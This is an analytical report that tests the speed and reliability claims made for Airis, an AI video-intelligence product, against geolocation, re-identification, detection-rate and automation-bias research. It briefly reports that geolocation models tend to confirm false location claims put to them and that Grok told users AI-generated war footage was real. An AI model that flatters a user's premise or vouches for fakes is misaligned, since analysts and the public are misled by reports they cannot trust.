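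Combining sound with pictures over long periods is also difficult. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that open models largely fail on a test that requires both for videos averaging more than half an hour. A practical system can avoid part of this problem by processing short clips and storing the results, as You and colleagues did. It then depends on the stored descriptions to connect an event in the first minute with its consequence in the fortieth.

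### Where someone recorded a clip

If a file has no coordinates, software must work out the location from clues in the picture, such as signs, road markings, plants, buildings and the side of the road on which people drive. The two main approaches are to use a general multimodal model to infer the location from these clues, much as a person would, or to use a specialized system that compares the picture with millions of others whose locations are known.

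*Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its system turns a photograph into an embedding and compares it with 4.1 million photographs with known locations from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to produce a shortlist of at most a dozen places. A second model then examines each candidate, including street-level pictures taken nearby, and selects one. This second stage improves precision the most. On one set of photographs, it raised the share placed within a kilometer from 9% to 33%. The process takes about a tenth of a second per picture.

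The table gives the newest results for several kinds of image. The first two rows come from *Pinpoint*, and the two rows for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, come from *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026). *LocationAgent* (2026) tested Seed-1.6-Vision, a commercial model, on images from the Chinese web. The last row, for the GeoVista system, comes from *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), which introduced the PAVED test.

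| System and images | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint, web photographs | 20.5% | 47.4% | 63.5% |
| Pinpoint, street views | – | 35.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2, web photographs | – | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, EarthWhere images | – | 18.0% | 26.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision, Chinese web images | 2.0% | 47.7% | 64.3% |
| GeoVista, PAVED images | – | 39.2% | 45.0% |

These systems find the right city or region fairly often but rarely the right neighborhood. On PAVED, GeoVista and three other methods each placed fewer than 3% of the images within 500 meters. A record such as "Market Street, east entrance of the market hall" would need to be accurate to perhaps 20 meters, which is far more precise than any result in the table.

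However, investigators have some advantages over the test conditions. The tests cover the whole world, while police looking into a collision usually know the city. A video also has many frames, and if one shows a readable shop sign, a single map search can be enough to find the place. Clips are hard to locate when they contain no text and come from places that few people have photographed. Pinpoint can return only locations already in its collection, and it will not recognize a street that has changed since it was photographed. *GeoContext* (2026) notes that Mapillary, a volunteer collection of street-level pictures, covers Western Europe and North America densely and mainland China thinly. A bombed district might well be both thinly photographed and changed since the pictures were taken.

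*GeoContext* also reports that models tend to confirm false claims about where a picture was taken. An analyst who asks such a system "Is this Market Street?" may get a yes even when it is a different street. A better question is which features of the picture support or rule out each candidate street.

Newer general models are not always better at identifying locations. In a chatbot comparison published by GIJN, an organization for investigative journalists, OpenAI's GPT-5 put a city street in the wrong country after an older OpenAI model had identified the street correctly. Both models are now old, but the case gives buyers a reason to repeat location tests whenever a supplier changes its model.

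### Lining up clips in time

Two people who film the same event rarely start at the same moment, and the clocks in their devices may differ by seconds or hours. If both clips have sound, software can slide one soundtrack along the other and measure how well they match at each position. The best match gives the time difference. Suppose the bang is at 0:09 in the bystander's clip and at 1:47 in a doorbell camera's recording. The difference is 98 seconds, so if two people leave the van at 0:14 in the bystander's clip, the same moment is at 1:52 in the doorbell recording.

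Sound travels at about 343 meters a second. If one microphone is 170 meters farther from a bang than the other, aligning the two clips by that sound will put them out of sync by about half a second. That error is harmless for working out who entered a building, but it could reverse the order of two gunshots from different places. Aligning the clips by a flash of light avoids this delay if both cameras recorded it. Echoes and repeated noises can also produce a false match. A second shared event is a useful check because the interval between the two events should be the same in both clips.

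Many security cameras record no sound. Software must then rely on events visible to more than one camera, such as a traffic light changing or a bus passing, and must recognize the same bus from different angles. *SYNCR* (2026) tested how well multimodal models reason across separate videos, using computer-generated scenes for which the right answers are known exactly. The models did fairly well at putting events in order but badly at comparing how objects moved, where the best score was 29.8%. Older signal-matching methods are therefore probably better suited to fine timing than a general model.

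### Recognizing the same person or vehicle

Re-identification means recognizing the same person or vehicle in footage from different cameras. The technique resembles clip search. Software cuts out each person, turns the cutout into an embedding and looks for close matches from other cameras. Training teaches the model to ignore changes in angle and lighting, so it matches people mostly by clothing, build and anything they carry. It therefore works best over minutes or hours and may fail when someone takes off a jacket. Many vehicles, such as white vans, look alike, but lettering, dents and stickers help distinguish them if the footage is sharp enough.

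*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tests the broader skill of answering questions that depend on several cameras at once. Of its 6,000 questions about scenes filmed by two to eight cameras, 2,250 concern a surveillance network. To count the people in such a scene, a model must recognize when two cameras have recorded the same person. Eleven models scored between 11% and 48% on counting in the surveillance scenes. They scored between 27% and 39% on choosing the camera with the best view of an activity, where guessing gives about 25%.

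These numbers don't reliably show the limit of current technology. The newest commercial model in the test was GPT-5.2. Most models received only 16 frames from each camera, and software generated the questions without human checking. Some results are also very odd. For example, on questions about the order of events in the surveillance scenes, one small open model scored 83% and GPT-5.2 scored 22%.

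A product's performance with many cameras depends on engineering choices, such as how images are fed to the model, as well as on the model itself. When Shah and colleagues tiled the views from all the surveillance cameras into a single image for each moment, the same small model's score on questions about positions rose from 18% to 34%, but its score on the order of events fell from 83% to 71%.

Face recognition is more mature. The software finds a face, turns it into an embedding and compares that with a stored collection. It can return a ranked list of candidates or only those above a set threshold. NIST, which has tested such software for many years, reported in 2018 that the best algorithms failed in fewer than 0.2% of searches of a collection of 12 million people when the photographs were good portraits. Algorithms have improved since then.

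Poor images, however, caused trouble in the same NIST tests. For at least 10% of the images, the right match often came up, but its score was too low to separate it from false matches because the image was low quality or the person had aged. A human examiner then had to decide. Those images were still mostly portraits, whereas in field imagery people look away, move, wear hats and stand far from the camera.

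Distance alone can spoil a search. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a scene 10 meters wide, a face 15 centimeters wide covers about 29 pixels, and the eyes are only about 12 pixels apart. Compression and motion blur remove further detail. Software can enlarge the picture, but it only estimates the added detail, so the resulting face may match nobody or the wrong person. Oracle does not say whether Airis uses faces to identify people, a method the law restricts in some places.

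### How errors compound

Errors accumulate across processing steps as they do across the entries of a record. Suppose that software must find the right clip, place it correctly and recognize the same van in a second clip. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, about 73% of the results would be fully correct. With five steps, the figure falls to 59%. For all three steps to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

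A dark or shaky clip makes every step harder, so these errors are related too. Imagine an archive in which half the footage is clear and half is poor, and each step is right 99% of the time on the clear half and 81% on the poor half. Each step still averages 90%. All three steps succeed together for 97% of the clear footage and 53% of the poor footage, or 75% overall, which is close to the result of the simple calculation. An agency that tested the product only on clear footage would not discover that it fails on nearly half of the poor footage.

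If an analyst or a separate program catches and corrects half of the errors after each step, each step's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all three are right rises to about 86%. Extra footage also helps. If two cameras each have an independent 80% chance of yielding a usable view of the van, the chance that at least one does is 96%. This is the best technical argument for putting many sources into one system, as Airis says it does.

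However, analysts can check only the records they see. They can open a link and find that the software misread a shop sign, but they get no record to check if the sampling skipped the moment when the bag changed hands or the search ranked the right clip 60th. Measuring these misses requires people to watch a sample of the original footage in full and compare their notes with what the software found.

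## Testing the claims about speed, reliability and field experience

Airis says its software can make some video analysis tasks 150 times faster, according to SiliconANGLE. The article doesn't identify the tasks, the footage or the older method Airis used for comparison.

The size of a speedup depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst who plays quiet security footage at eight times normal speed gets through 1,000 hours in 125. Software that processes the same footage in 6 hours and 40 minutes is 150 times faster than watching at normal speed, but only about 19 times faster than this analyst. A speed figure also means little without the number of machines and their cost, because video is easy to divide among computers. A customer that rents ten times as many can process an archive in roughly a tenth of the time with the same software.

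Two of Airis's partners make less precise claims about speed. TLV Partners' *The New Battlefield*, which explains why the firm invested in Airis, argues that work which once took a team of analysts days now "needs to happen in minutes". Oracle writes that extracting the details of a short clip by hand "could take hours or days". Both claims are consistent with a 150-fold speedup, which would cut three eight-hour days to about ten minutes. But TLV describes what agencies need, Oracle describes how long the work takes by hand, and neither reports a timed test of Airis's software.

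### From one task to the whole job

Even if the factor of 150 is right, it applies only to "some" tasks. TLV's list of the work that a single clip requires includes identifying objects, which computers do quickly, and linking an unknown person to a known network, which usually takes other records and a good deal of judgment. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

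speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that went to the faster task, and *s* is how many times faster that task becomes. If reviewing footage takes 80% of an analyst's time and becomes 150 times faster, the result is:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 150) ≈ 4.9

If review became 150 times faster, 32 hours of it in a 40-hour week would shrink to about 13 minutes, but the other eight hours of work would remain. Even instant review would make the whole job at most five times faster. Review that was ten times faster would already make the job 3.6 times faster, so most of the benefit comes well before a factor of 150. The share of time spent on review matters more than the exact factor. With review 150 times faster, an analyst who spends half the week on it would work about twice as fast overall, and one who spends 95% of the week on it would work almost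 18 times as fast.

Someone also has to check the software's results. If that takes two hours of the same week, the overall gain falls from 4.9 to 3.9.

A convincing test would measure the time from the arrival of the footage to the analyst's finished answer, with and without the software. It would also compare the accuracy of the answers, since a search can be faster simply because it is less thorough.

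### "Never missed"

The launch announcement, as Globes reproduces it, promises AI agents "helping ensure critical signals are never missed". The first two words make this a promise of help, not a guarantee. Still, a reader will come away with the idea of a system that finds everything, so it is worth working out what that would require. Besides recall (the share of relevant clips found) and precision (the share of flagged clips that are relevant), the calculation takes two more quantities:

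- False-alarm rate = irrelevant clips flagged ÷ all irrelevant clips
- Base rate = relevant clips ÷ all clips

Suppose an agency has a million clips, of which 100 are relevant to an investigation. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000. The software has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It finds 95 of the relevant clips and misses five. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 irrelevant clips, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore:

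95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, but the software can still be useful. If each clip lasts nine seconds, watching the whole archive would take 2,500 hours, while checking 10,094 alerts at 30 seconds each would take 84 hours. The agency would save about 97% of the viewing time but miss five clips, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those clips show.

Airis or its customer can change the balance by moving the match threshold. The table uses invented but plausible figures for the same million clips:

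| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Relevant clips found | False alarms | Precision | Time to check alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 417 hours |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 9 hours |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% | 1¼ hours |

A team looking for a hostage might accept the low threshold and bring in more people to check alerts, but a control room with two people on a night shift could not handle the extra alerts. Only flagging every clip guarantees 100% recall, and analysts would then have to review the whole archive.

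The base rate can matter even more than the threshold. Suppose investigators seize a phone with 1,000 clips, 100 of them relevant. With the medium threshold the software again finds 95 of the relevant clips but raises only nine false alarms, so its precision is 91%. A product that seems excellent to a forensics team could therefore seem useless to an agency scanning public posts, where relevant clips are much rarer.

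It is also hard to show that a system misses almost nothing. If it finds all 300 relevant clips in a test, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar clips. Checking a sample of the footage that the software ignored doesn't help much when relevant clips are rare. In the example, the software missed five clips among the 989,906 it didn't flag. If people watched 10,000 of those unflagged clips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding none of the five. Testers need to plant clips whose contents they know, or use an archive that people have already searched thoroughly.

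Adding agents doesn't help with this problem, even if they "scale infinitely" as promised in the announcement. If twice as many agents process twice as much footage at the same threshold, they will also produce twice as many false alarms.

### Faked and recycled footage

Software can also describe a fake video accurately without detecting that it is fake. If someone generates a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, the caption "missiles hit Tel Aviv" matches the footage but is false as a report of events. Ordinary measures of recall and precision won't reflect this error unless the testers count fakes as wrong answers.

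The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced many such clips. TechBriefly (2026), summarizing work by the BBC's verification team, reports that one AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views. Another fake showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire while residents feared real attacks. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that by 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated images and videos.

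Some of this material served governments, but much of it was made for profit. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, attributes it both to state narratives and to individuals seeking clicks and revenue. An expert told Copeland, a BBC Verify journalist, that AI tools now do in minutes what used to require professional video production. An intelligence agency may therefore have to deal with fakes even when no adversary is trying to deceive it.

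Old footage with a new caption is at least as hard to deal with. PolitiFact traced a video of a huge explosion, supposedly from the war, to a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015, and a photograph to a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023. PolitiFact's Weyand found that a clip of an Iranian missile attack on Israel was from October 2024. The attacker, weapon and country were right and only the date was wrong, so an analyst who checked theclip against a map would have found nothing wrong. A missile clip with 70 million views came from a video game, according to IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos* (2026).

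A detector of AI-made video should pass the Tianjin clip, because the explosion was real. Fact-checkers identify recycled footage mainly by reverse-image search, which looks for earlier copies online. Airis's technology should suit this well, since a search by embedding can find near-copies even after someone has cropped or compressed a clip. But the search works only if the older copy is in the collection. On the disconnected government clouds that Oracle advertises for Airis, software can't search the open web, so Airis's software would depend on the archive the customer had loaded.

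Software and people detected some AI-made images and video during the war. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* describes a picture of an Iranian missile with a slogan about Jeffrey Epstein's island written on it. Two AI detection tools flagged the picture as edited, and a reverse search found the original, which didn't have the writing. Other fakes were caught by eye. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, identified a fake picture of wrapped bodies at a school by its duplicated details. Factnameh, in *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, compared a supposed photograph of a radar station with the real station. The fake had a solid octagonal antenna on the ground, while the real one has round panels and sits on top of a large building. That check required knowing what the station looks like, and a better image generator could have got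 the shape right.

Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, repeatedly told users that AI-made images and videos of the war were real. EBU Spotlight reports that people have also dismissed real images as false. Google's SynthID looks for an invisible watermark, which is strong evidence that a Google tool or another participating tool made the clip. Many generators don't add this watermark, so a clip without it may still be AI-made.

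None of these cases includes an error rate, and a detector's rate can change whenever a new generator appears. When fakes are rare, false alarms can also outnumber the fakes a detector catches. Suppose 500 of 10,000 clips are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips. It would flag 450 fakes and 475 genuine clips, so an agency that deleted everything flagged would lose more real footage than fake.

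A fake is more dangerous to a system that combines sources when it has been copied many times. Extra cameras improve reliability only if they are independent, and 300 posts of one video are still one source. Software that counts them as 300 reports of an attack will rate the attack as more likely with each repost. Neither the announcement nor Oracle's post mentions how Airis handles copies or fakes. A buyer should ask about this early because the product takes in social media.

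### October 2023

Airis offers its record in war instead of test results. Friedman said in an interview carried by CTech that requests for help began immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the seven employees and their volunteers were deploying the system within days. He said there was no time to build the company slowly, but "we instantly saw what worked and what didn't".

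The Jerusalem Post reports that Airis's processing helped security forces identify and locate hostages, and map militants and the areas where they were active. It also credits the platform with providing an early intelligence picture that became critical in the chaotic first days.

All of this comes from Airis or from articles based on what Airis told journalists. The Jerusalem Post states the part about hostages as fact, but it doesn't identify an agency, a case or a number of people, and nothing in the article suggests a second source. Rona Segev of TLV Partners praised the company's "unusual speed from founding to real-world deployment" in a statement that Chowdhry reproduces, but TLV is an investor. TLV's November 2023 post, *Patriotism as a Service*, calls Airis "incredible" and promises more soon, but doesn't describe any work for the security forces. This omission is only weak evidence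 against the story, since a company in stealth is unlikely to have wanted its investor to describe secret work during a war.

The story is plausible, because other improvised teams did similar things in the same weeks. ISRAEL21c's *How volunteers used AI to identify the missing from October 7* describes one led by Karine Nahon, a data scientist at Reichman University. Within days it had 1,500 volunteers and 200,000 videos. Ordinary face recognition often failed because faces were hidden or injured, so the volunteers wrote new software and identified people by voice, tattoos, jewelry and the patterns on pajamas. When they noticed white Toyota trucks in some of the attackers' videos, they trained the system to find these trucks in all the videos. They began with a list of up to 10,000 missing people and cut it to about 4,300 in three days. After three and a half weeks, they had established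 what happened to all but 50.

A Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2023) describes another group, roughly 100 people working from an advertising agency's offices. Refael Franco, a former deputy head of Israel's cyber directorate, oversaw its platform, which compared faces in militants' posts with photographs from hostages' families. The group shared the platform with security officials. The Organization for World Peace reports that Franco's project identified about 60 missing people in two weeks and produced leads on five others.

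These accounts make it easier to believe that seven people and some volunteers could field a useful tool within days, but harder to know how much credit Airis deserves. Nahon's team alone was reporting to 15 government and security bodies. If an agency learned from three groups, and from its own officers, that a hostage appeared in a certain video, each group could truthfully say it had helped. Both of the other efforts produced a count of some kind, but Airis had not produced one two and a half years later.

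"Locating" hostages may also mean less than finding where they were hidden. Video could show where someone was on the day of the attack. In one case, a local businessman's phone number on a wall behind a hostage revealed the neighborhood in Khan Younis. But Franco said that captors kept moving the hostages, and Nahon said that they disappeared from view once they were in Gaza. Much of the help from Airis and the others was probably in establishing who had been taken and where a camera last recorded them, which was valuable to families and the army.

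### Can war replace a benchmark?

The announcement describes the product as "validated by the analysts who rely on it, not by benchmarks". The Next Web found this thoughtful as a description of quality but slightly worrying as disclosure to buyers. Behind the phrase is an argument that Airis has never set out in full. It seems to need four premises:

1. Footage from real operations is unlike the footage in benchmarks.
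2. Software that developers build on real footage will therefore work better in the field than software they tune to benchmarks.
3. Analysts notice the software's mistakes, and the developers correct them.
4. Analysts under pressure abandon tools that don't help, so if they keep using one, it works.

The conclusion is that years of use by working analysts are better evidence than a test score.

This claim has much merit, because field use tests software on the actual job, which a benchmark only approximates. Some video benchmarks do so poorly, since models can answer many of their questions without seeing the video. Analysts in October 2023 also had good reason to be strict, because a wrong identification could mislead a family or a rescue team. And no benchmark tests whether software can handle a broken file from an unknown camera or give an answer in time to be useful. A developer probably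 learns more about these practical problems from a week in a war room than from months of laboratory testing.

The first premise is true, but the second is weaker because the "real footage" comes mostly from one war. Software adjusted to southern Israel and Gaza may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The white Toyota trucks Nahon mentioned were a very good clue to the attackers' movements that month, but they would be a poor one at a border crossing where farmers drive the same truck. The videos that arrived after 7 October also came largely from the attack itself, so a large share of them were relevant. For a customs agency watching ordinary traffic, the rate would be much closer to one relevant clip in 10,000, and the same software would raise far more false alarms for each real find. Airis says it now works for governments around the world, which may have broadened its experience.

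The third premise is only half true. Analysts complain about false alarms, but they never see the clips that the software failed to flag. Friedman's "immediate" feedback must therefore have been mostly about false alarms, unless someone was also watching the footage in full. Such feedback could even make a product worse. Developers who respond to it will tend to raise the threshold for flagging a clip, and every increase adds misses that nobody reports, so recall falls while the analysts become more satisfied.

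A case from the same war casts doubt on the fourth premise. The Israeli military used face recognition from Corsight, another Israeli company, together with Google Photos. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the program began as a search for hostages and grew into a hunt for anyone with ties to militant groups. The system flagged the poet Mosab Abu Toha, and soldiers took him for interrogation. Two days later the military released him and called it a mistake. In a statement, the military said it had acted on intelligence about contacts between civilians and terrorist organizations, so the software may not have been the only cause. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the investigation's finding that the technology "wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants" at times. The military kept expanding the program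 anyway. The case shows that an army under pressure may keep a tool for reasons other than accuracy, though Corsight's errors are not evidence of how accurate Airis is.

Selective memory and survivorship bias further weaken the fourth premise. People are more likely to remember the clip that led to a hostage than an afternoon lost to bad leads. Airis can cite the customers who stayed, but its announcements would not mention an agency that tried the software and dropped it.

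There was also no comparison group. Nahon's list of missing people shrank from 10,000 to 50, but some of those people would have turned up without any software, because they phoned home or a hospital identified them. Measuring a system's contribution requires knowing what would have happened without it, or with a rival's product. It would have been impossible, and wrong, to withhold a promising tool from half of the searchers in October 2023 to make that comparison.

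Wartime use therefore supports some of Airis's claims much better than others. If the October account is right, the software ran on messy footage and analysts found it useful. But wartime use can't support the claim that it "never missed", because field results don't show how many misses there were. Benchmarks have faults, but they can be used to count misses because the people who built them know the right answers.

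### Real and synthetic training data

Friedman told Calcalist that Airis trains its AI on real operational data and that the AI "is not trained on synthetic data or based on developers' assumptions." Synthetic data is computer-generated material, such as a simulated street with cars. His statement is the only support for this claim, and Airis has not published a comparison of models trained on the two kinds of data.

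Real footage contains the shake, glare, compression and odd angles that the software will encounter in use, while simulations tend to leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. But every label on synthetic footage is correct, because the designer knows exactly what is in each frame. A simulation can also produce a thousand examples of an event that real cameras have recorded only twice, and show that event in other countries, at night or in the rain. A product with most of its early experience in one war might need that variety.

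Operational data also needs labels, which usually come from analysts. If analysts accept a wrong suggestion from the software and the company trains on their decisions without checking them, the model learns to repeat the mistake with more confidence.

It is also unclear how much of the training Friedman's statement covers. Seven people could not have trained a large video model from scratch within days. They presumably adapted existing models, in which case most of the training took place elsewhere, on data that Airis did not choose. Friedman also argues that competitors' generic models leave analysts overwhelmed. Running a generic model and Airis's product on the same new footage would test this claim.

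### A fair field trial

An agency could test all of these claims together. It would start with footage from several closed investigations whose answers it knows, from a region where Airis has not worked, and withhold the footage from the company until the trial. It would then add enough clips with known contents to bring the number of relevant clips to at least 300, along with some AI-made videos and some old footage with false dates. The added clips should look like the rest of the archive, since clips that stand out would make the software seem better than it is.

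Analysts would work on each case in one of three ways: with their present tools, with Airis, or with a good general-purpose model and a simple search program. Comparing Airis with the third option would show what it adds to technology that anyone can buy. Each analyst should use different methods on different cases, in random order, so that a skilled analyst or an easy case doesn't decide the result. The company should not change the software or its threshold during the test.

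The agency would count total hours, including setup and checking, and the relevant clips that each group found and missed. It would also record how many alerts were false, how far off the locations were and how many fakes ended up in the final reports. The people grading the reports wouldn't know which method had produced each one. Separate results for dark, shaky and silent footage would be more useful than one average. If the Airis group finished in a fifth of the time and found as much, the speed claim would look very good, even if the test never showed a factor of 150. If it was that fast but missed twice as many clips, the agency would know that the faster method was less thorough.

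Some of this testing already happens in public. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, ran 500 location tests on AI models and on Google Lens, the tool that investigators already used. Bellingcat repeated the tests two months later because new versions had come out. An agency would also need to repeat its tests when new versions come out.

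Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold footage than to withhold performance figures. An agency could publish the software's recall, false-alarm rate and hours saved without showing any footage, although it might not want adversaries to learn which kinds of footage the software handles badly. It could at least share those figures with other governments considering buying the software.

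## What is left to human judgment

Airis says its AI agents free analysts to concentrate on "the judgment calls only they can make", but it has not said which calls those are. Friedman's list of what government AI must understand, published by Globes, includes "what requires human judgment". This complicates the promise, because software that decides which cases need a person has already made a judgment about every case.

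Decision support is software that performs calculations and may suggest a solution, which a human expert can accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses this definition for military AI. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone accepting it. For example, a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile. If the same system displays the missile and waits for an officer to press a button, it is decision support. Some systems fall in between because they act unless someone objects in time.

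By this definition Airis sells decision support, since its reported outputs are records, search results and alerts. But any such product also makes many small decisions that no analyst accepts or rejects, such as which frames to sample and which clips fall below the alert threshold.

The argument that the analyst remains in charge assumes that the software's selection of footage includes what matters, and that an analyst looks at the selection, can check it against the original video and is free to disagree with it. If so, whatever the agency does next is a human decision. The argument is reasonable, and the links from Airis's records to the footage support it, but it fails if any of its steps is wrong.

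### Footage the analyst never sees

In a targeting case, the software may miss the clip that would clear a suspect. Suppose an analyst searches for a white van near the site of an ambush and gets six clips that fit. A seventh, from a bakery's camera, shows the same van loading bread across town when the ambush happened. The search left it out because the bakery is not near the ambush site. The analyst could study the six clips carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

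A second search for the same van elsewhere at that hour might find the bakery clip. Software makes that search easy, but someone has to think of it, and a team may not do so once it has found what it was looking for.

Researchers call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission when they act on wrong advice. Most of the experiments described below measure errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omissions. There is therefore less evidence about errors of omission, which matter most for a product that filters footage.

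### Time and means to check

Faster software doesn't necessarily give people more time to check each case. The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group handled more than 100 times as many.

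Much of the work that disappeared was probably clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, and automating it doesn't weaken anyone's judgment. The risk lies in how the time saved is used. Airis can save an agency hours of work, but the agency's commanders decide whether to give analysts longer on each case or ask for more cases. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

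An analyst also needs to be able to check the software's output. TLV Partners describes Airis's combined picture as one that "no single analyst, and no single camera, could ever provide alone". If that is right, a single analyst will struggle to verify it too. The analyst can open six links and confirm that each clip contains a white van, but it is harder to confirm that it is the same van in all six. The software matched the vans by comparing embeddings, and the analyst may be no better at matching them than the software.

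### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues tested it in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

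The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, skill in practice rounds and attitudes to AI. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging for armies that train their officers well, but the cadets were students doing a simple task, and the two surveys were three years apart.

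Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that distrust is a far bigger problem than deference. That figure is probably misleading. The researchers describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, and they count 516 of them for the cadets. Yet the number of all easy trials with AI advice would have been about:

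236 cadets × 5 easy trials × 0.44 ≈ 519

The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would be counted as having rejected good advice.

In the same study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The cadets were adjusting their trust to the evidence. Analysts who use Airis would need test results to do the same, and the company has published none.

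People defer to AI much more when they can't check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a simulated drone mission. They saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot that called itself fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than guessing.

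Holbrook and colleagues did not intend this as a model of real targeting. Their percentage isn't strictly comparable with the West Point figures, because it covers only cases where the machine disagreed. Still, the difference is large, and a likely reason is that the cadets could look at the evidence again. That supports Airis's approach of linking each record to its footage, if analysts have time to open the links.

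*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring than it seems. The British study, co-written by someone at the UK's defense laboratory, asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-made. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong for half of them. On average, participants agreed with correct guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40. The paper concludes that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful.

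But people also agree with guidance by coincidence. Participants in an earlier study, who had no guidance, classified 67% of the faces correctly. At that rate, they would have matched the correct guidance on 26.8 faces and the wrong guidance on 13.2. The guidance produced about 3.5 extra matches when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong, so it seems to have influenced people about equally in both cases. Pearson and colleagues found that people followed AI advice no more than human advice, so the problem may be deference to advice in general.

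Professional experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the other studies used paid online participants, who had little reason to be careful.

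Radiologists, however, did badly in an experiment that the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Searching a gray image for a faint sign of trouble resembles reviewing poor footage more than the West Point task does.

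The ten correct suggestions illustrate how good performance can make people less vigilant. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As Airis's software improves, its remaining mistakes may therefore become harder to catch.

Friedman's idea of software that calls in a person when needed has a related weakness. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a system that passed cases to people when the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of 122 such cases. Help based on its top two answers raised human accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, and human judgment was therefore needed, the gain was only five points, too small to distinguish from chance.

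An agency can reduce the problem by having analysts write down what they see in a clip before the software's description appears. It can also add records with known errors to the queue and count how many its analysts accept, to measure how often they defer to the software.

### How well analysts do alone

Supporters of such software can reply that people without it also make serious mistakes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar images, a monotonous task in which targets are rare. Without help, they found 78.7% of the main targets.

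Rejecting a machine's output can also be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

But giving trained people a good detector doesn't always improve their results. Smith and colleagues also tested the same personnel with software that marked possible targets, and it barely helped. The hit rate with these cues was 79.4%. Participants accepted about 27% of the false cues and rejected about 22% of the correct ones. They averaged 103 minutes with cues and 89 without, a difference the researchers consider too uncertain to count. The cues had flaws like those of systems already in service, and a better aid could well give a better result.

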